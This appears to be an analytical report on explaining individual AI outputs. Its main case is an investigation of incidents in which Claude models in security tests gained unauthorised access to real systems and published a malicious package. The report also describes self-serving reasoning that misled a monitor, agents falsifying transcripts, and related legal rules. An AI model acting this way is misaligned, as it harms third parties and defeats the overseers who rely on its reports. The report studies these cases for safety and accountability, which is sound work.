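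They applied the method to two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become harmful in other ways. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts (35 pairs for the first and 148 for the second) and kept the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the good and bad responses. They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new responses. Compared with the 100 features chosen by activity, more of these features changed the behaviour in both models, and their average effect was larger.

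The "provocative" feature came first on both lists. Steering a well-behaved model with it raised harmful behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. This is good evidence that the feature can cause both problems, but it does not establish whether the feature caused a particular bad response, because the researchers averaged the attributions over many pairs and tested the features on new responses.

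The formula also works for a single response, but it is least reliable where a feature's effect levels off. There, a small change in activity makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing the feature completely would change the output. An investigator should therefore use attribution to choose which features to ablate, not to replace the ablation.

### Models with planted rules

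Estimates of effect also did best in *Pando*, a benchmark in which the right answer is known. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Each model received ten facts about a case, such as the price and colour of a car, but its rule depended on only one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

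An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. The table shows its average accuracy in per cent, with margins of error of about two points.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
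| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

If the model had learned to tell the truth, asking it worked best. Otherwise, gradients and the RelP attribution method helped by about three to five points. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

To find out why some tools didn't help, Zhong and colleagues examined each tool's scores for the facts. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but at most about 2% for the SAE methods. With the logit lens, which turns intermediate activations into word predictions, 47% of the variation depended simply on which fact was being scored. Gradients picked up the facts the model used, while the tools that didn't help mostly responded to whatever it had read.

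Looking inside the model still gave only a modest advantage. A simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost as high as RelP, although the comparison unfairly favored the program, which was given the form of the rules. Knowing the rule also doesn't establish which fact decided a given case, because more than one fact may have been enough to produce the answer.

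### From a reading to evidence about the case

An investigator needs a base rate from matched controls before she can use a feature reading as evidence about one output. Suppose a "concealment" feature was active when an agent deleted a log file without permission. If the feature is active in 45 of 50 such runs, but also in 40 of 50 runs in which the user asked for the deletion, its activity would raise a prior probability of concealment of 50% to only 53%.

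An investigator should search the controls in the same way she searched the disputed run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions suggested awareness of a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, they would flag 39% of transcripts that involved no such awareness. Reruns of the disputed prompt can't serve as controls for features that are active on the prompt itself, because those activations are the same in every rerun. For those features, she needs similar prompts that don't lead to the behaviour.

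She should also intervene on the feature in this run. If she sets its activity to its average and resamples the output, using random features as a control, she gets the rates needed to bound the probability of necessity. Increasing a feature's activity can show that it is able to change outputs, but not that this output depended on it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding one direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but that removing it didn't eliminate their ability to represent the language. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading a concept and steering with it together as a stronger test than either alone.

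An investigator can intervene on NLA readings too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the NLA's description suggested that the model had planned to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

In another test, they changed a description so that the model would be penalised for even numbers instead of rewarded, and the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the internal state to the choice, but it doesn't show that the state was a belief about rewards. It could equally have been a representation of the instructions. A successful intervention supports the claim that the feature affected the output, but whether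 the feature's label is correct has to be tested separately.

Finally, an auditor needs to know what the reading adds to the transcript. She can test this by asking two analysts, one with only the transcript and one who also sees the readings, to explain the output and predict the results of edits that haven't been run. Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, lack such a comparison. Without it, she may count the same evidence twice, because the output of a tool that reconstructs the text from the activations will naturally match what someone concludes from reading that text.

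## An investigation of three real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that combined transcripts, reruns and activation readings to explain what its models had done in real incidents. During security evaluations earlier that year, three Claude models had reached real computer systems and gained unauthorised access to some of them. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. An unnamed research model broke into an unrelated company's system and later stopped without being told to. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident,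 which it has examined only briefly.

### The withdrawn claim about belief

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), attributed the attacks mainly to a false belief. In this account, the models took the real systems they found for parts of the exercise because the prompt ruled out internet access. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It also noted that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but the company warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

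The evidence for the belief was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write between actions. Mythos 5 regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. By September, Anthropic had decided that this reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic regretted having made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

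The new diagnosis combines biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, with recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

The remedy depends on which account is correct. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating such incidents, calls a harmful action a mistake if the AI system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. A simple filter may stop a confused model, but a model deliberately subverting its developers would get around it.

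It was reasonable for Anthropic to consider a mistake first. The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs, but only 18% after researchers removed an instruction to analyse what the situation meant for its goals.

The findings about Mythos 5 don't fit either definition well, because the model did more than fail to notice a danger but fell short of knowingly causing harm. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning. But early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then talked itself out of the idea that the registry was real.

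### Four methods and their limits

There is no known answer against which to check an explanation of why a model acted as it did, so *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the Alignment Forum post, relies on independent experiments that reach the same conclusion. Anthropic used four methods.

| Method | What the investigators did | Limits they state |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Read what the model wrote before each action | Models don't write down everything that affects them |
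| Follow-up questions | Cut the transcript at some point, inserted a question and sampled the answer | The wording affects the answers, which may also be biased |
| Interpretability tools | Compared readings of the activations with the model's text and actions | The tools can invent details and are hard to interpret |
| Resampling | Edited the transcript and ran the model from that point | The edits may be unrealistic, and earlier harmful actions remain in the transcript |

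Anthropic trusts the first two methods most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about interpretability tools and resampling, which are sensitive to how researchers set them up. This ranking is surprising, because the July error came from reading the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that resampling doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, so resampling seems the best of the four for finding what an action depended on.

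In Anthropic's tests of its monitoring software, an AI monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the investigators gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The model's talk of a simulation had misled the monitor, much as it had misled the people who wrote the July report. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it caused.

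The four methods are also not fully independent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends collecting lines of evidence that don't share weaknesses. Reading the reasoning and asking follow-up questions both rely on the model's descriptions of itself. The two interpretability tools use the same activations, so their agreement is more a check on the tools than a second source of evidence about the model.

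Language models also graded most of the results, and the investigators could not check every grade by hand. They trusted differences between conditions more than absolute rates, since a badly calibrated grader should affect all conditions similarly.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated results that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

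This gap probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question that nobody had asked the original model. They also hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access. Someone who had read that would reasonably need more evidence before concluding the systems were real.

The investigators got more convincing evidence by asking Mythos 5 the same question at many points in the transcript. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online around action 1,400. Signs that the systems were real accumulated throughout. After the transcript's second compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier text to save space, the figure jumped to about 40%. The model's stated view therefore seems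 to have depended heavily on what was in its context, not only on the strength of the evidence.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on the supposed audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers to a question described as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of a belief.

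None of this establishes what the attack depended on. To test this, Anthropic edited the transcript at action 67, where the model was about to commit to its plan, and let the model continue for five turns. Some edits added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and others added signs that it was fake.

| Evidence added at action 67 | Reasoning states that the target may be real | Model acts outside the sandbox |
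|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a real system | about 88% | about 45% |
| Signs of a fake system | almost never | about 45% |

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it was sure that the internet was simulated, making it less sure should have reduced the attacks. The edits greatly changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". The result was similar at an earlier point in the transcript, action 58, where the model acted outside the sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw.

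The 45% should not be taken too literally. In another experiment at action 67, which covered a single turn and used a different measure, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time. The rise from 11% to 88% in statements that the target *may* be real doesn't mean the model had become convinced it *was*.

The edits may have been too weak. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that an incomplete intervention can make a factor look irrelevant when it isn't. A stronger edit did have an effect. When the investigators added a line saying that the server was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went on to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

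The answer to whether the attack depended on evidence about the internet therefore varies with the strength of the alternative evidence, much as zero ablation and mean ablation can give different answers about the same attention head. The two results probably mean that Mythos 5 would continue for as long as it could treat a simulation as possible. This supports Anthropic's charge of recklessness, but the July account is also partly right, because the model stopped pursuing its original plan once the context ruled out a simulation.

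Part of the explanation may be that the model was already pursuing the plan. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This tendency to continue a plan also limits the resampling experiments, since every rerun began with a transcript full of the model's earlier choices.

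### The stop that seldom happened again

The most encouraging fact in the July report was that the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and ended its attack. But when Anthropic ran the model again from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. The investigators then changed the transcript or wrote the start of the model's next piece of reasoning.

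| Change | Model stops within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name or other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by calling the situation simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by calling the situation real | 100% |

The first two rates are enough to estimate how far the stop depended on the real name. The calculation is this report's own, not Anthropic's. With p1 = 0.055 and p0 = 0, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is

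(0.055 − 0) / 0.055 = 1

The probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that the real name would have produced a stop in a run without it, is

(0.055 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.055

In general, this second formula gives only a lower bound, but it is exact when p0 is zero. If we take the rates at face value, the real name was necessary for the stop but far from sufficient.

However, a rate of zero in a sample doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, and Anthropic doesn't state how many reruns it made. If an event never occurs in n reruns, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. With 200 reruns, that upper limit is 1.5%, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity falls to 1 − 0.015/0.055, or 0.73. With 50 reruns, the upper limit is 6%, which is higher than the 5.5% in the unedited case, so the lower bound would be zero. The 5.5% is also an estimate,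 which adds to the uncertainty.

The choice of replacement also matters. A fictitious company name removes a sign that the system is real and suggests that it is fake. Deleting the name or replacing it with a random string might have produced a few stops.

In the other rows, the model always stopped when its reasoning began by stating that the situation was real, compared with 14% of the time after a neutral opening. The neutral opening is the better control because inserting any text might change what follows. The model seems to stop reliably once its reasoning clearly treats the target as real, but seeing the company's name rarely leads to a stop, though it did in the original run.

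"The model stopped because it recognised a real company" is therefore a fairly good explanation of this one output, but it would be a badly wrong description of how the model usually behaves. Readers could easily have mistaken one good outcome for a general tendency, which is the reverse of applying an average to a single case.

Even if the model was unlikely to stop at one point, it might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if whatever kept it going at one point also kept it going at the next, the attack might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which case is closer to the truth.

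The mistake that preceded the attack was much more typical of the model. The model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, then decided that it was a complete replica. When the investigators replayed this period, the model concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of replays. A few of the signs it found did suggest a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast for a real connection. But when separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence alone, they judged that 66% of the pieces favoured a real internet, compared with only 31% in the original reasoning.

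The attack also seems to have depended on the model having no permitted way to quit. The research model's intended target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. In another set of reruns, the investigators added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. This result is compatible with the explanations based on biased reasoning and the open internet connection, and it suggests that such an instruction could be a simple fix.

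### Permission and Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this explanation by adding different kinds of evidence to the model's transcript.

| Addition | Any action against the company | Attempts to change data, bypass a login or scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
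| Banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Note to the model that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

As expected, more evidence that the company was real made little difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference. The results also show that edits to a transcript can change what a model does in this kind of evaluation, so the lack of an effect on Mythos 5 at action 67 is less likely to mean that the method can't detect any effects.

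Follow-up questions gave a much less stable answer. In 75% of its replies, Opus 4.7 said that it was authorised. When the investigators then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It may have had no settled view until someone asked, in which case neither reply tells us what it "believed" during the attack. In reruns of the key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

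### Looking for unspoken doubt

Anthropic used two tools to look for signs that Mythos 5 doubted the simulation without saying so. One was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. The other was the template lens (T-lens), which interprets a single activation by measuring how closely it resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text.

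The investigators looked at sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. The T-lens showed raised scores for words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of the token positions in these sentences, compared with 8.2% in matched control sentences. No words of doubt appeared in the text.

The difference may be real, but it says little about any particular sentence. By this report's own calculation, the ratio of the two rates is 11.6 / 8.2, or about 1.4, and the share of raised readings in excess of the control rate is

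(11.6 − 8.2) / 11.6 = 0.29

About 82 of every 116 raised readings would be expected anyway. Even if the other 34 all reflected doubt about the simulation, any single reading would have only a 29% chance of reflecting it, so it would probably not be a sign of doubt. The true share could be higher only if calling the environment simulated also suppressed some readings that would otherwise have occurred, and Anthropic gives no evidence of that.

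The NLA results are harder to assess because they lack a similar base rate. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the NLA's descriptions suggested that something was real. The investigators excluded passages whose own wording might have prompted this. But "real" can be ambiguous in such a description. One example mentions a real payment page that had just loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. To interpret the 19%, an auditor would need to know how often the same signal appears when a model's environment really is simulated.

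The investigators also applied NLAs to the model's answers to follow-up questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) that called the model's actions harmless and its environment simulated, the descriptions repeatedly indicated rationalisation, for instance by mentioning "a justification for continuing". Because of the text-inversion problem, these descriptions may reflect only what the model was writing. As Anthropic points out, the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and a description of that argument would also mention a justification.

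For the research model, the investigators could compare answers in which it carried on with answers in which it stopped. In 210 of 300 answers, the model said that it wouldn't attack a real target but then carried on with its task, and 10 of those 210 (about 5%) showed a stable signal of rationalisation. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This supports the tool, but perhaps only weakly, because there may have been very few such answers. If they were the 15 in which the model said it wouldn't proceed and then didn't, the same 5% rate would produce no signals about half the time.

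Anthropic calls the interpretability results for Mythos 5 weakly suggestive but inconclusive on their own. That seems right, especially since no tool in the CHIVE experiments predicted the effects of edits better than the transcript alone. The company's reversal would still be justified without the interpretability results, because the strongest evidence against the July account came from questioning the model and changing its input.

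### The search for a cause in training

Even a good explanation of the run leaves open why Mythos 5 was prone to reason this way. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and could not identify a single root cause.

One possibility was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, had also rewarded biased reasoning. If so, biased reasoning should have become more common during training. But mild forms fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% near the end.

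The investigators also searched for cases where a model excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying the setting was simulated. This excuse appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, mostly in computer tasks where flaws had made the intended solution unavailable. The claim that the setting was simulated was true in those tasks, because the websites were fake. In one group of these tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5, which behaved much better in most later tests, had a higher late rate of 0.21%. A model might still learn from such episodes to assume that unfamiliar surroundings are simulated, but these figures don't explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than Opus 5 in most later tests.

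A more promising lead was some training that Mythos 5 had not received. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. Only one was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

To test the effect of such training, the investigators took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it further with a broader set of these tasks. They scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The average score was about 5.2 for the original checkpoint, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained with the broader set.

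In the courts' terms, this is evidence of general causation. It shows that the training can reduce biased reasoning and makes it plausible that omitting it contributed to Mythos 5's general tendencies. It doesn't establish that the training would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package. A more direct test would start the retrained version at action 67 of the incident transcript and count how often it went ahead, although the transcript up to that point contains choices the retrained version might never have made.

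The score also may not capture what went wrong. On average, Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning. But in a simulated version of the security exercise, Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The amount of biased reasoning probably doesn't explain this difference by itself.

The 82% figure suggests that Mythos 5's conduct in the real incident was not a fluke. However, an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs. The runs resemble the incident in many ways, but the most important difference is that their surroundings were simulated, so a model that said so was right.

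### What outside investigators have seen

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of the reasoning in it. The reruns are harder to repeat because they require a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the task would trigger the security filters on several of its released models within the first 7,000 tokens.

An independent check therefore requires privileged access. Anthropic has an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to employees and a wider set of transcripts for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

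METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, but that work is no substitute for an investigation of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of that report. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

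METR's investigation of another incident shows some of what outsiders can do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They could compare many agents in the same incident, whereas Anthropic had only a few runs from each of several incidents. But there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Rerunning a model from a falsified transcript would test what it does after events that never happened.

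## What reporting rules, audits and liability claims ask for

Anthropic wanted to know why its models had attacked real systems, which is partly a question about what happened inside the models. Regulators and courts usually ask other questions, such as whether an AI system led to someone's injury or how a company used a customer's data. A population-level finding can answer some of these questions but is little help with others.

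| Occasion | Causal question | Could a population-level finding answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a serious incident under the EU's AI Act | Did the system lead to the harm? | Often, because a reasonable likelihood is enough |
| Explaining a decision to the person affected, under the same Act | What part did the system play? | Only in part |
| Explaining an automated decision under EU data protection law | How did the company use this person's data? | Only if one known rule applies to everyone |
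| Claiming compensation in the EU for a defective product | Did a defect cause the damage? | Yes, unless the manufacturer rebuts it |
| Giving expert evidence in a US federal court | Depends on the lawsuit | Only for general statements |
| Reporting a critical safety incident in California | Does the event fit one of four categories? | Rarely |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Did poor safeguards foreseeably lead to an attack? | It could help show that the attack was foreseeable |

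None of these rules asks which attention heads or features produced an output, although someone might use such evidence to prove something else.

### Incident reports in the EU

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider of such a system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The provider must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If someone has died, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

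The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause when the harm would not have happened "in its concrete form" if the system had worked properly. This is the ordinary "but for" test, but the words "in its concrete form" probably help it handle backup causes. If a system's error kills a patient on Monday, and something else would have killed the patient on Friday, Monday's death still depended on the error. The test would still miss two simultaneous errors that were each enough to kill the patient.

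A system can also cause harm through a person's decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would have been easy to spot. Whether the provider must report this doesn't depend on why the system made the mistake.

Suppose that doctors miss the condition in 60% of such patients after a "low risk" label and in 40% without one. If these rates apply to the patient, the probability that the label was necessary for the missed diagnosis is between 0.33 and 1. This range would not establish causation in a court that requires "more likely than not", but it should be enough to show a reasonable likelihood. However, the draft also refers to harm that was "more probable" not to have occurred, which makes the threshold unclear.

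A low threshold makes sense for an early-warning system, and so does Article 73's permission to send an incomplete report first. Anthropic partly withdrew its July account two months later, which shows why an early report should separate what happened from why it happened.

Evidence of a fundamental rights violation may have to be about a population. The European Commission considers these violations reportable only if they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Because this harm is a pattern across many candidates, rejection rates are better evidence of it than an explanation of one rejection.

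For now, Article 73 has no practical effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of Commission slides about the proposal, explains that duties outside the postponed sections may formally apply, but nobody has to follow them yet because no system counts as high-risk. Even once the postponed sections apply, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

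Article 55, which the Omnibus did not postpone, separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents involving those models. The voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance calls for a root cause analysis, which should describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Of all the rules here, this comes closest to calling for an explanation of a single output. Editing the prompt and resampling would provide much of that explanation, whereas a circuit found on other prompts could only suggest what to test.

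### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Like the incident rules for such systems, the right takes practical effect in December 2027.

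The duty to explain a decision falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, which may have no access to the model's weights. The bank can state whether an employee reviewed the model's recommendation and how often employees overrule the model. That rate helps describe the system's role, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. To do that, an applicant needs to know what in her application affected the decision.

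Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and data protection law often does. In Austria, a phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated their credit insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, sets out what the customer could demand. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, and handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

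For a simple scoring system, a general description and the customer's data are enough to explain an individual result, because the company applies one known formula to everyone. Suppose a company awards up to 40 points for income, 30 for having missed no payments and 30 for time at the same address, and requires 60 in total. A customer who scores 25, 0 and 20 falls short with 45 points, but would have passed with 75 if they had missed no payments.

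A language model that reads applications has no such formula. To find out whether the missed payment mattered, the company would have to remove it from the application and run the model again, several times if the output is random.

Changing one fact at a time can mislead even with the simple formula. A customer who scores 10, 0 and 10 would reach only 50 points without the missed payment, and also 50 with the highest income score. Neither change alone gets the customer a contract, but together they bring the total to 80. The company would have to mention the combination, or the customer might conclude that neither fact mattered.

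datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the court as requiring a company to explain how it used someone's data to obtain "a specific result". A description of what the system usually does would therefore not be enough unless the system treats everyone in the same known way. Because the judgment is about how the company used the data, an experiment that changes the inputs suits it better than a diagram of the model's circuits.

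### Claims for defective products

The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in May 2026. People can claim for injuries and for some damage to property or data, but not for the loss of data they use professionally. If an agent deleted a customer's files, the customer might therefore get compensation for family photographs but not for business accounts.

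In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, whatever mechanism is responsible. Population-level findings can be good evidence of a defect. For example, if a hospital's software writes the wrong patient's name in a quarter of the records that mention a name twice, that error rate suggests a defect.

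The directive then makes it easier to show that the defect caused the damage in an individual case. A court must presume causation if the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. According to the preamble, courts should base this judgement primarily on similar cases. If a patient received someone else's medicine, a court could presume that the software's known fault was responsible.

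In the Lipitor litigation, American judges refused to accept general causation as proof of specific causation. The directive allows something close to that inference, but lets the defendant rebut it. The hospital software's manufacturer could rerun the patient's record and show that the software writes the right name, or produce a log showing that a nurse selected the wrong drug. This seems a fair division of the work, since the manufacturer usually has the model and the patient doesn't.

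A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical complexity. The preamble gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as one example of such difficulty.

Claimants with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove causation or rely on one of the other presumptions to establish it.

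A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge when it controlled the product. A published interpretability finding that similar models confuse repeated names would weaken that defence, even if it couldn't explain the error in the patient's record.

### Expert evidence in American courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Since December 2023, it has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. These include sufficient facts, reliable methods and "a reliable application of the principles and methods to the facts". The Ninth Circuit applied this standard in *Engilis*.

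The rule allows testimony about population-level findings. According to the official note to its 2000 amendment, an expert may teach the jury general principles without applying them to the case. A researcher could therefore explain how name mover heads usually work, if that would help the jury decide something in dispute. To testify that those heads caused the disputed error, she would need a reliable way to apply the general finding to that run. Whether the heads matter depends on the lawsuit, and a claim about a defective product may not involve them.

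In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would extend Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. The proposal could affect activation readings. If a company submitted a natural language autoencoder's description of what its model was planning, the judge would have to consider whether the tool was reliable and whether the company had applied it reliably to that run. The high rates of unsupported claims that Lek and colleagues found would be a serious obstacle to admitting the description.

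The proposed rule would probably not affect the disputed output itself. A transcript of an agent deleting a database is evidence of what the agent did, whether or not the agent's judgement is reliable. The rule is more likely to affect an AI monitor's verdict that the deletion was deliberate, because the value of that verdict depends on whether the monitor is right.

### Incident reports and a lawsuit in California

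California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of incident:

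- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three definitions require a link between an event and harm. An agent that escaped its test environment and broke into a company's computers would not meet the third definition if nobody was hurt.

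The fourth kind of event requires no harm, but someone has to decide whether the model's techniques were deceptive. A transcript in which the model disables a monitor and then reports that the monitor is working would be much stronger evidence than an active feature labelled "deception", which would be weak evidence by itself. The developer's report has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to explain the model's mechanism.

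In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Population-level evidence is well suited to judging foreseeability, because if agents in earlier tests had often tried to escape their environments, OpenAI had reason to expect that others would.

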